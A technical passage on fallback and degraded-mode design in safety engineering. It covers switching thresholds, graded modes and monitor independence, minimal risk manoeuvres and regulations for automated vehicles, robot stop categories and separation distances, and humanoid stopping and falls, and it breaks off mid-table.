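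Simplex sorts states into recoverable and unrecoverable, but many triggers are only evidence of a fault. Two sensors may disagree, or an agent may make an unusual request, even when nothing is wrong. The designer has to decide how probable a fault must be before switching is worthwhile.

Let p be the probability that the fault is real. There are four possible outcomes, each with its own harm:

| | Fault is real | Nothing is wrong |
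|---|---|---|
| Carry on | H | 0 |
| Switch to fallback | F1 | F0 |

The expected harm of carrying on is pH. The expected harm of switching is pF1 + (1 − p)F0. Switching is better when

pH > pF1 + (1 − p)F0

Collecting the terms in p gives p(H − F1 + F0) > F0. As long as the fallback does less harm than carrying on with a real fault, this means

p > F0 / (H − F1 + F0)

Suppose H is 100, F1 is 10 and F0 is 5 for a car that can pull into an empty lay-by. The threshold is 5/95, so the car should pull in if there is more than about a 5% chance that the alarm is real. If the only place to stop is a busy traffic lane, F1 might be 40 and F0 might be 30, which raises the threshold to 30/90, or about 33%. The same evidence can justify a fallback in one place and not in another, so a single fixed threshold will often be wrong.

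The rule also shows the drawback of waiting to be sure, which may bring better evidence and raise p but leaves the fallback fewer options and so raises F1. If a delay raises F1 from 10 to 90 in the lay-by example, the threshold rises from 5% to 33%. Once F1 equals H, the threshold is 100%, and switching can no longer help even if the fault is certain.

### When most alarms are false

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose that in 10,000 hours of operation there is one real fault, which the detector catches, and 100 false alarms. When an alarm sounds, p is 1/101, or about 1%, which is well below the 5% threshold for a full stop.

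A milder mode, such as driving more slowly, protects less well against a real fault but costs little if the alarm is false. With F1 at 40 and F0 at 0.5, its threshold is 0.5/60.5, or about 0.8%, so an alarm with a 1% chance of being real justifies it. The totals for all 101 alarms show the difference:

| Response to every alarm | Harm from the real fault | Harm from 100 false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
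| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Full stop | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| Mild mode | 40 | 50 | 90 |

Stopping at every alarm does five times as much harm as ignoring them all. The mild mode is slightly better than ignoring them, but that advantage disappears at 120 false alarms for each real fault.

This is the main argument for having several graded modes. The mild mode and the full stop do equal harm when 40p + 0.5(1 − p) = 10p + 5(1 − p), or at a p of about 13%. The system should therefore carry on when p is below 0.8%, use the mild mode between 0.8% and 13%, and stop above that. The earlier threshold of 5% no longer applies, because we calculated it by comparing stopping only with carrying on. If a designer adds a mild mode without raising the threshold for the full stop, the system will stop too often.

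The mild mode also allows time for a second check. Suppose this check confirms 90% of real faults but only 5% of false alarms. Of the 101 alarms, it would confirm an average of 0.9 real ones and 5 false ones. For a confirmed alarm, p therefore rises to 0.9/5.9, or about 15%, which justifies a full stop.

False alarms also change how people behave. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 fighter had six systems to warn pilots that they were about to hit the ground. The warnings often came too early and annoyed pilots, who ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The warnings also couldn't help an unconscious pilot. The engineers who developed the next system, Auto GCAS, decided that it had to be "nuisance free" and able to fly the aircraft itself. It pulls the aircraft up automatically, and ASTM uses this kind of ground collision avoidance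 as an example of runtime assurance. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the totals as 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These totals don't show how many pull-ups were unnecessary, but a system that often took the controls from fighter pilots for no reason would probably not stay in use for long.

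Simulations of automated driving provide more direct evidence for graded modes. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) made a driving model miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected car crashed in all ten runs, and cars with a safety layer never did. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no direct danger, a safety layer that could only brake to a full stop let the car finish one of ten routes. A version that only released the throttle for obstacles in the next lane finished seven, also without a collision. The test put full stops at a disadvantage because each run ended when the car stopped. It also used only stationary obstacles and assumed that the car detected its lane correctly.

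Another design restricts the system in three stages. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) fitted a small rover with a monitor that capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle, lowered the cap to 1 metre per second when it got closer, and finally stopped it until a person approved a restart. They then simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the rover's neural network could command. The caps slowed the rover in the bends, and it completed the course without a safety stop.

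Designers could replace the steps with continuous adjustment, which gives finer control but is harder to verify than a few separate modes. Jäger and colleagues discuss safety filters, which change each unsafe command as little as possible, and blending, which mixes the commands of the two controllers. Filters can switch rapidly on and off near the safety boundary. Blending can make the two commands cancel out, for instance if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right.

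### Keeping the monitor independent

The second check in the example raised p from 1% to 15% only because it made different mistakes from the first. If both relied on the same dirty camera, they would raise the same false alarms, and p would stay at 1%. They might also miss the same real fault.

Sha's first requirement for Simplex is that faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches to it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex guarded against faults in the complex controller, but that a fault in the operating system could also crash the monitor or the simple controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a later version that moved both to a separate chip. Nesti and colleagues kept them on the same computer but in an isolated virtual machine without internet access. Their monitor used only lidar, while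 the neural network's side of the system used the camera.

Even so, one of their choices depended on the network. They kept the rover's side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They considered this safe partly because the network could not normally command more than 1 metre per second, a limit that their simulated attack removed. The rover still got through, but a monitor's settings should not assume that the component it monitors is working properly.

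Running a second copy of the same software adds little independence. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main worry about digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. For similar reasons, a model's estimate of its own confidence is a weak trigger for switching if used alone. Bansal and colleagues say such estimates can flag unreliable outputs but guarantee nothing. The same is true of a language model's judgment of its own answers, which is one reason to use a separate classifier to trigger a change of model.

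Full separation also has a drawback, because the untrusted side often has information that would prevent needless stops. Bansal and colleagues worked out when a safety layer can use that information. Their safety layer guards against failures of a car's main obstacle detector. It may use the lane detector, because neither detector depends on the other, so a failed obstacle detector can't affect the lane detector's output. It may not use a processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer. If the obstacle and lane detectors fail together, the car is at least as likely to fail as it would be with a fully separate safety layer, and usually more likely, but never more likely than with no safety layer.

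The monitor also has to be as trustworthy as the job requires. Nagarajan and colleagues state that if an aircraft function needs the highest level of assurance, so do the monitor, switch and recovery function around it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that engineers need assurance that no AI failure can cause the monitor to fail. This assurance is practical only if the monitor is simple, so a second large neural network is a poor choice.

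### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

A system with one threshold can switch back and forth whenever conditions hover around that threshold. Suppose the office agent goes into read-only mode when more than 5% of its permission checks fail. If the failure rate drifts between 4% and 6%, the agent will keep switching in and out of the mode, perhaps leaving a job half-finished each time. Designers prevent this with hysteresis, which means setting a stricter threshold for leaving the mode than for entering it, such as a failure rate below 1% for ten minutes.

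Nesti and colleagues used a wide gap in another experiment, where a neural network balanced a pendulum upright. Their instability index was 0 when the pendulum was perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller could certainly recover. The monitor took control from the network when the index reached 1 and returned it only when the index fell below 0.1. Jäger and colleagues, by contrast, found that varying their extra hysteresis setting made no systematic difference. Their robot already had to return to a small inner region before the main controller could resume, so the two thresholds were far apart even without the extra setting.

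A wider gap keeps the system in fallback for longer after a false alarm, which raises F0. If a cautious return rule doubled the mild mode's F0 from 0.5 to 1, its threshold would rise from 0.8% to 1/61, or about 1.6%. An alarm with a 1% chance of being real would no longer justify even the mild mode. Designers therefore have to set the two thresholds together and recheck both if anyone later loosens either one.

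## Automated vehicles: where to stop and when to keep driving

When an automated car can no longer drive normally, it can stop where it is, head for a better place to stop, or keep driving within tighter limits. Reaching a better place usually takes longer and requires more of the car's equipment to work, so the fault that forces the car to stop may also keep it from reaching the safest places.

### From a straight stop to a refuge

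The simplest minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is a straight stop, in which the car brakes without steering. In an in-lane stop, the car steers to stay in its lane as it slows, and in a shoulder stop it changes lanes to get out of traffic. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a study from Keio University, lists these as types 1, 2 and 3 in ISO's standard. A car in better condition may be able to drive on to a refuge, such as a lay-by or a parking area.

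| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | Leaving the lane on a bend |
| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering, detection of lane markings | Standing in a live lane |
| Shoulder stop | All of these, plus sensing of the next lane and the shoulder | A collision while changing lanes |
| Drive to a refuge | All of these, plus a map, a known position and several minutes of reliable driving | A second fault on the way |

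The first part of ISO's standard sets minimum requirements and test procedures for only the straight stop and the in-lane stop, leaving the shoulder stop to a second part. It also omits how a car detects a failure and decides to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. A car could therefore meet the requirements for braking even if it started the manoeuvre too late.

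According to the Keio study, a shoulder stop is preferable to an in-lane stop under the standard, and a vehicle should generally avoid switching to a more complex manoeuvre partway through. For example, a car that has already slowed to 30 km/h in its lane would have difficulty merging into traffic moving at 100 km/h.

Even the simple manoeuvres use a lot of road. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a and a time of v/a. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) therefore needs about 163 metres and 9 seconds to stop.

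If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap between the two cars shrinks by 1.5 × 36.1, or 54 metres. A driver following two seconds behind starts with a gap of 72 metres and stops 18 metres short of the car ahead. A driver one second behind starts with only 36 metres and hits the car unless they brake harder.

### Stopping with the sensors that still work

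The Keio researchers worked out which manoeuvres a car can still perform on a motorway after different sensor failures. The car they modelled had one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. They asked what information the car would lose if some or all of the sensors that supply that information failed completely.

Without its front cameras, the car can't detect lane markings, so according to the study it should not try to keep or change lanes, which leaves only stopping in a straight line. Without its right-hand camera, it can't judge whether the shoulder is usable (traffic keeps right in the study), so it should stay in its lane. If either the lidar or the radar covering an area fails, the other can still measure distance and speed there, but less reliably. If both fail, the car has a blind area.

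The researchers' strategy is to treat each blind area as if it contained a hazard. If the blind area is ahead, the car assumes that the vehicle in front has stopped at its last recorded position or, if it had detected nothing there, that there is an obstacle 200 metres away. If the blind area is behind, the car assumes that a vehicle is approaching at the speed limit. If it is to the side, the car assumes that a vehicle is keeping pace with it. The car then chooses among seven manoeuvres, which are versions of the straight stop, in-lane stop and lane change, plus one in which it waits in its lane for a chance to move right. While waiting, it may hold its reduced speed for at most another 200 metres.

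The researchers tried the strategy in three simulated scenarios:

| Failed sensors | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and front radars | Own speed 25 m/s, last known vehicle 100 m ahead, another 50 m behind at 27 m/s | Stopped in lane, 1.3 m short of the assumed obstacle |
| Lidar and rear radars | Own speed 22 m/s, vehicle 80 m ahead at 20 m/s, another 50 m behind at 30 m/s | Stopped in lane without a collision |
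| Lidar and left-hand radars | Own speed 25 m/s in the middle lane, vehicle in the right lane 50 m behind at 27 m/s | Changed lanes after 7.5 s and again after 12.1 s, then stopped on the shoulder |

The second scenario included a comparison with a car that braked at a constant 4 m/s² from the start, which caused the vehicle behind to hit it after 2.75 seconds. Under the new strategy, the car held its speed at first, which gave the driver behind time to react, and braked only when it got too close to the vehicle in front.

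The first scenario is harder because the car has to weigh an assumed hazard in front against a real vehicle behind. The researchers require the car to stop within 90 of the 100 metres, which takes braking of about 3.5 m/s². If the car holds its speed of 25 m/s to protect the vehicle behind, the required braking rises to 4 m/s² after about half a second, and the strategy then puts the danger in front first. The researchers acknowledge that a closer, faster or slower-reacting driver behind might then hit the car, and that the right priority in this case needs more study. A design that assumes the worst about every blind area can therefore cause a rear-end collision when the road ahead is clear.

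The 1.3 metre margin is also smaller than it looks, because the simulation counted the car as stopped once it slowed to 2 m/s, and braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another half metre. Three scenarios can't show how often the strategy would work, and in each one the researchers told the car which sensors had failed. A car that had to detect the failures itself would have less time. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* also reports that the strategy tended to be too hesitant about moving towards the shoulder, and a car that waits too long ends up stopping in its lane.

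### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car while a person stays ready to take over. According to the Keio researchers, the regulation provides for an emergency manoeuvre that brings the car to a controlled stop in its current lane, braking at 4 m/s² or harder when safety requires. They add that a 2022 European Union regulation requires designers to account for whatever performance is left when a failure affects the brakes or steering.

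UN Regulation 185, from June 2026, is much broader, covering buses and lorries as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It can't take effect before the period for objections ends in late January 2027. The regulation states when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it should get there or where it should end up, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposed guidance. Under that guidance, the vehicle should be at a complete stop with the parking brake on.

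The regulation leaves so much open because it relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. One of the drafting group's chairs described the rules this way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Manufacturers must also run audited safety management systems and monitor their vehicles on the road (UN News, 2026). A manufacturer can therefore choose an in-lane stop, but must justify it.

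The regulation distinguishes between driving features that rely on a person as a fallback and features that do not. SAE objected to an assumption in a draft of the guidance that one group could meet a lower standard than the other. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE's view is that a vehicle with either kind of feature must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). GlobalAutoRegs reports that the experts later dropped a related explanation from the guidance because they had not fully explored how fallbacks might differ between the two kinds of feature.

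In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with a European road safety group, proposed amending the text so that a car relying on a person would fall back to a mitigated risk condition whenever there is too little time for a safe handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they want to avoid handing control to somebody who is unprepared. Canada separately proposed requiring the driving system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. This would make choosing a stopping place one of the system's required functions, so an assessor could ask what other places it had evaluated.

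China's new national standard is more specific. A car must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes stopping at the roadside unsafe. In Level 3 cars, the system can't be switched on again until someone restarts the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

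The Chinese standard requires a car that can reach the roadside, whereas the emergency manoeuvre in Regulation 157 only has to stop the car in its lane. Reaching the roadside is expensive to design for, because a car that must still change lanes after a failure needs spare sensors at the sides and rear.

### Comparing places to stop

A stopping place is only as good as the manoeuvre needed to reach it. A simple formula puts the two on the same scale:

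total risk = risk of the manoeuvre + (risk per minute in position × minutes until cleared)

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that stopping in the lane has a manoeuvre risk of 1 and a position risk of 2 per minute. Stopping on the shoulder has a manoeuvre risk of 5, because the car must cross a lane, but a position risk of only 0.1 per minute. If somebody clears the car after t minutes, the total risk is 1 + 2t in the lane and 5 + 0.1t on the shoulder. These are equal when 1.9t = 4, or after about 2.1 minutes, so stopping in the lane is better only if somebody will clear the car sooner than that.

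A refuge might have a manoeuvre risk of 8 and a position risk of 0.01 per minute. With these illustrative figures, the best choice changes twice as the wait gets longer:

| Minutes until cleared | Lane | Shoulder | Refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 21 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 60 | 121 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

The refuge overtakes the shoulder after about 33 minutes.

Designers should compare stopping places using the average clearance time, which can be far longer than the typical one. If nine cars in ten restart within a minute and the tenth waits an hour for a tow truck, the average is 6.9 minutes. The lane stop then has an average risk of 14.8 and the shoulder stop 5.7, even though the lane stop is less risky nine times in ten. Clearance also takes longer when many cars need help at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

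The fault changes the figures. If the car has lost its right-hand sensors, the risk of moving to the shoulder might be 25 instead of 5, and stopping in the lane would be better for waits of up to about 13 minutes. The position risk depends on the surroundings, since a stationary car just beyond a blind bend is in more danger than one on a straight road. It may also change while the car waits, such as when night falls.

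No single ranking of stopping places will suit every fault. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues argued in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021) that a car needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions (MRCs) to cope with different kinds of degradation. The Keio researchers say the levels in this hierarchy depend on the surroundings and the time available. The formula is one way to order the levels, provided the designer recalculates it for each fault.

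How often a car stops matters too. Suppose one car makes ten shoulder stops a year and another makes two lane stops, each lasting ten minutes. The first has a yearly risk of 10 × 6, or 60, and the second has 2 × 21, or 42. The second car stops in worse places but has the lower risk because it stops less often. If both of its stops were on the shoulder, its risk would fall to 12.

### Building places to stop

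The formula treats the available stopping places as fixed, but road builders can add new ones. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of stopping place. The hard shoulder is the most widely available but leaves the car closest to traffic. An emergency refuge lane lies on the far side of the shoulder and has room for several cars in a row. A safe harbour is a small car park within a motorway junction, with a barrier between it and the main road.

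These are part of a wider BSI ranking that García and colleagues report. It runs from designated parking areas, which carry the lowest risk, through lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes, to stops that completely block a traffic lane. BSI adjusts the risk for conditions such as weather, traffic, and what or whom the vehicle is carrying.

To find out how long each space in a refuge lane should be, the researchers had three people drive their own cars along a lane and pull in ahead of a parked car. Each driver did this ten times each at 10, 20 and 30 km/h, speeds that represent an impaired car that has already slowed down on the shoulder. The researchers adjusted the results for cars that had not finished in the centre of the lane. The average space needed ranged from 9.8 metres for the shortest car at 10 km/h to 12.9 metres for the longest at 30 km/h,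 and the researchers recommended a minimum of 13 metres.

That minimum looks tight. At 30 km/h, the longest car needed 12.9 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 metres. If its results followed a normal distribution, more than two in five stops would need over 13 metres. The tests also used human drivers in working cars, and García and colleagues accept that a vehicle with extensive sensor failures may need more room. They suggest that longer cars approach a little more slowly.

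The capacity of a safe harbour depends mainly on the distance between the exit ramp and the entrance ramp. Suppose the ramps are 150 metres apart and each has a curve with a radius of 50 metres. The curves take up 60 metres, and cars need another 45 metres to slow down and speed up, which leaves 45 metres for parking. With cars parked at an angle of 60 degrees, each space takes up 2.9 metres, so 15 fit on each side, or 30 in all. The same design holds 100 cars if the ramps are 250 metres apart but only 12 if they are 125 metres apart, and the researchers advise against building one that short.

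Reaching either kind of refuge can mean driving some way with a fault. At 30 km/h, a car needs eight minutes to travel 4 kilometres along the shoulder. García and colleagues therefore recommend using all three kinds of stopping place together and having road authorities weigh the danger of stopping near traffic against the danger of driving on. A car also needs advance information on whether a refuge has a free space, or it could drive to one that is full. Nobody yet knows how many spaces automated cars will need, and many road design standards don't generally allow extra access points on junction ramps.

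### Continuing within a restricted ODD

Some faults don't require the car to stop. An impaired car can keep driving in a restricted operational design domain (ODD), a smaller set of conditions in which it can still drive safely, such as lower speeds, fewer types of road or daylight only. This is a form of degraded mode.

The car's remaining sensing range can determine the new speed limit. The car has to be able to stop within the distance it can see. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², the highest safe speed v for a clear view of d metres comes from

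0.5v + v²/8 = d

This gives the following limits, before any safety margin:

| Clear view ahead | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 200 m | 137 km/h |
| 80 m | 84 km/h |
| 20 m | 39 km/h |

A car whose forward sensor range falls from 200 to 80 metres can no longer drive at 130 km/h. It could stay on the motorway at 84 km/h, but traffic would then approach from behind 46 km/h faster. It is better for the car to leave the motorway for roads where 80 km/h is a normal speed. With a range of only 20 metres, it could still drive on quiet city streets if its other sensors could detect people stepping into the road.

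The car may be outside its restricted ODD when the fault occurs. For example, if a fault on the motorway leaves the car fit only for city streets, it has to get off the motorway first, and that drive needs the same scrutiny as any other minimal risk manoeuvre. If the next exit is far away, stopping on the shoulder may be better.

Even within a restricted operational design domain, a car should go only where it can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition. The car that has lost its long-range sensing can continue at 80 km/h only if it could still reach an acceptable stopping place after a second failure. If the first fault left the car with no backup, it should drive no further than the nearest good place to stop.

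#### Restricting a whole fleet

An operator can apply a restriction to every car at once. In November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis stopped driving on freeways but continued to operate on city streets. A fleet-wide restriction makes sense when the doubt concerns something all the cars share, such as how their software handles a type of road, because every car may then fail to detect the problem.

Freeway driving is a natural capability to remove first. A car at 105 km/h has about seven times the kinetic energy it has at 40 km/h, and stopping in a freeway lane is much more dangerous than stopping on a side street. Passengers can still reach most destinations without freeways, although some trips take longer.

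The restriction also moves some risk to city streets, where cars that would have used the freeway spend more time among pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. An operator therefore has to compare the harm avoided on freeways with the harm added in the city. Suppose freeway driving accounts for 10 units of harm in a month and the longer city routes would add 3. The restriction then prevents a net 7 units, which the operator can weigh against the lost service. If the underlying fault also affects city driving, removing freeways will reduce its consequences without fixing it.

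### Whether to set a minimum standard

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued that a stop should have to meet a minimum standard to count as an MRC. Without one, a manufacturer could fit too few side sensors, stop every impaired car in its lane, and truthfully report that each had reached the least risky state available to it. The Stanford post on attainable and expected conditions described this loophole.

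The UN rules leave this possibility open because, according to SAE's comments on GlobalAutoRegs, they don't define an unsafe stopping place. In July 2026, the experts drafting the guidance removed a passage about the chosen stopping place. They agreed to return later to cases where a car's position might have contributed to a collision before the car moved away, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The group revising the rules has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

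The case against a fixed minimum is that the best place to stop depends on the situation. In a tunnel without a shoulder, a car could not follow a rule against stopping in its lane. The rule could also make a car with failed sensors try to change lanes when stopping in its lane would be safer. Moving to the roadside can also be the wrong response. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

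This objection is a convincing argument against telling the car where to stop, but a minimum standard doesn't have to do that. The car can take the least risky option it has, while the standard determines whether the manufacturer may count the result as a success. If a car can't reach the shoulder because its designer provided no spare side sensor, it should still stop in the lane, but the manufacturer should have to report a failed fallback.

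A workable standard could specify what the car must still be able to do after a given fault. For example, it could require a motorway car to reach a usable shoulder after losing any one sensor. Where the car stops would still depend on the circumstances, but the standard would rule out designs that can only stop in the lane after such a fault. China's requirement that cars be able to change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre comes close, although its exception for severe failures needs a clear limit. If losing a single camera counts as severe, a manufacturer could use the exception to avoid fitting a second one.

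## Robots: when cutting the power is dangerous

Unlike a stopped car with its parking brake on, many robots need power to stay where they are. Their motors may be holding a load in the air, keeping a walking machine upright or steadying an instrument inside a patient. Switching the motors off removes the danger of powered movement, but it also removes that support.

### Three ways to stop an arm

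The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises. They differ in when the power goes off.

| Category | What happens | Effect on an arm holding a load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Brakes stop the arm hard, and a gripper that needs power may drop the load |
| 1 | The motors stop the arm, then power goes off | The load stops smoothly, then depends on the brakes and the grip |
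| 2 | The motors stop the arm and power stays on | The motors and gripper go on holding the load |

Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that when a category 0 stop cuts the power, the brakes must act at the same moment, because momentum would otherwise keep the joints turning. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm can leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A long load might then hit something that the path would have avoided.

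A hard stop also strains the grip. Suppose an arm carries a box sideways at 1 m/s. If the arm stops in 0.1 seconds, the box decelerates at 10 m/s², and the total force on the gripper rises about 43% above the box's weight. If the arm takes 0.4 seconds, the increase is only about 3%.

Once the arm is still, gravity becomes the main danger. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, warns that vertical axes and jointed arms can sink when the power is off, so a risk assessment has to cover this hazard. Joint brakes won't stop the load from falling if the gripper holds it by suction and the pump has stopped. The gripper needs a way to hold the load without power, such as a spring that keeps its jaws closed.

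A category 1 stop avoids the jolt but needs a working controller, so Universal Robots uses category 0 when a fault affects the safety-related parts of the control system. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises against category 0 unless unavoidable, because it can wear out the joint brakes.

Locked brakes can also trap somebody. If an arm has pressed a worker against a bench, cutting the power may leave the worker pinned. A manual from ABB describes how a robot responds to a collision. The robot cuts drive power and applies its brakes, then restores power so that the motors can back it up a short way and relieve the remaining force.

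### Working near people

Many robots would be useless in shared workplaces if they stopped whenever someone came near. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, allows several alternatives to stopping. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, found that the 2025 edition incorporated the content of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work with people, and increased the number of defined terms from 38 to 81.

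One of the new terms is monitored standstill. The robot stops with its power on while a separate safety function checks that it stays still. If it moves, the safety function cuts the power. This suits an arm that has to hold a part while a worker fastens something to it.

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person but has to keep its force and pressure within limits based on when people start to feel pain. Holding up a 10 kg part takes about 98 newtons, so capping the arm's lifting force at 80 newtons would make it drop the part. The controller therefore has to subtract the weight of the load and limit the remaining force. If someone enters the part's weight as 12 kg, the arm will push upward with about 20 newtons too much.

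#### Calculating a safe distance

Speed and separation monitoring depends on the protective separation distance, S, which is how far away a person must be for the robot to stop before they meet:

S = vh(Tr + Ts) + vr·Tr + B + C + Z

- vh is the speed at which the person approaches.
- Tr is the reaction time, from detecting the person to starting to brake.
- Ts is the time the robot then takes to stop.
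- vr is the robot's speed towards the person.
- B is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it.
- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds, stops in another 0.4 seconds and travels 0.2 metres while braking. C and Z together come to 0.1 metres. Then

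S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2 m

If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s, it can stop in 0.1 seconds and about 0.01 metres:

S = 1.6 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.1 ≈ 0.46 m

The slower arm can keep working with a person at less than half the distance the faster arm needs. Most of the reduction comes from the allowance for the person's movement, which falls from 0.8 metres to 0.32 because the slower arm stops sooner, leaving the person less time to walk into it.

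Both cases assume braking at 2.5 m/s², which gives a distance for any speed:

S = 0.26 + 0.74vr + 0.2vr²

The robot can therefore slow down gradually instead of switching between two speeds. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes work cells in which a laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows in proportion to how far a person has moved into the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. With the illustrative figures, the fields could end at 0.26 and 1.2 metres. The robot would then move at 0.5 m/s when the person was 0.73 metres away, slightly further than the 0.68 metres the formula requires.

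The result is only as reliable as the assumed speed of the person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) used 0.8 m/s for people near a small arm because the workspace was small. Excluding braking distance, its other figures give a required separation of about 0.33 metres, but at 1.6 m/s the same arm would need 0.51 metres. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites the fixed values in another standard, ISO 13855, of 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. A worker 0.46 metres from the slowed arm could easily reach for it, and at 2 m/s the required distance is about 0.54 metres.

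Cautious assumptions reduce the time a robot spends working. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute unnecessary halts partly to the assumption that people move at a constant velocity, and propose using measurements of their acceleration as well. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) instead recalculated the distance for each part of the arm ten times a second. Production took 11% longer than it would have with no safety stops, a smaller delay than with a conventional method that slows the robot according to distance.

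### Robots that fall over

All these modes assume that a robot can safely stand still or lose power. A two-legged robot stays up only because its software keeps adjusting its balance, so it can fall when the power is cut. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from an IEEE study group, puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, which is enough to injure or trap somebody underneath. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* warns that the legs of its four-legged robot don't lock when the power goes off, so it can slide or roll on a slope.

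An earlier version of Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, fell if it lost communication with its external safety controller, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility moved a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. It still keeps its deployed robots behind physical barriers, but it intends its next model to work near people without them.

#### Stopping on two legs

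Ding and colleagues at Siemens investigated how much of a humanoid robot's emergency stop could be certified with existing methods. They built a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, in which a Unitree G1 picked up and delivered small cubes. A light curtain monitored the open side, and a safety controller sent stop commands by radio. If the radio link failed, the robot was supposed to stop and stay balanced.

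Four ways of breaking the link were tested three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell. Twelve successes are encouraging but can't rule out frequent failures. A robot that fell in one trial out of five would still get through twelve in a row about 7% of the time.

The stopping time is also long for a machine near people. Ding and colleagues calculated a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, assuming the usual radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the longest delay their settings allow, 192 milliseconds, the response takes nearly 1.3 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2.1 metres, more than the width of the cell.

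A humanoid may tip over if it brakes too hard. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put the foot down before stopping. The separation distance must therefore allow for the slowest case, a stop in mid-step. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates whether the robot can still stop safely, so that the fallback can begin in time. Ding and colleagues point out that this gives a level of confidence, whereas certification needs evidence about how often the whole system fails.

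That evidence exists for ordinary machines. A Siemens reference design cuts power with two monitored switches, which together have an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid, balancing software replaces those switches, and nobody has established an equivalent failure rate for it. Ding and colleagues could use standard methods to account for the light curtain and safety controller, but not for what the robot does after the command arrives.

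Standing still is also safe only until the battery runs out. A humanoid that has stopped should sit or kneel while it still has enough charge to do so under control, unless the fault has affected its legs.

#### Falling with less damage

If balance is already lost, the robot can still influence how it lands. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained one network to predict unavoidable falls and another to take over and limit the damage. In its main setting, the predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average and misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls. The researchers then compared responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

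| Response | Average peak contact force | Contact with the head, hands or other protected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 99% |
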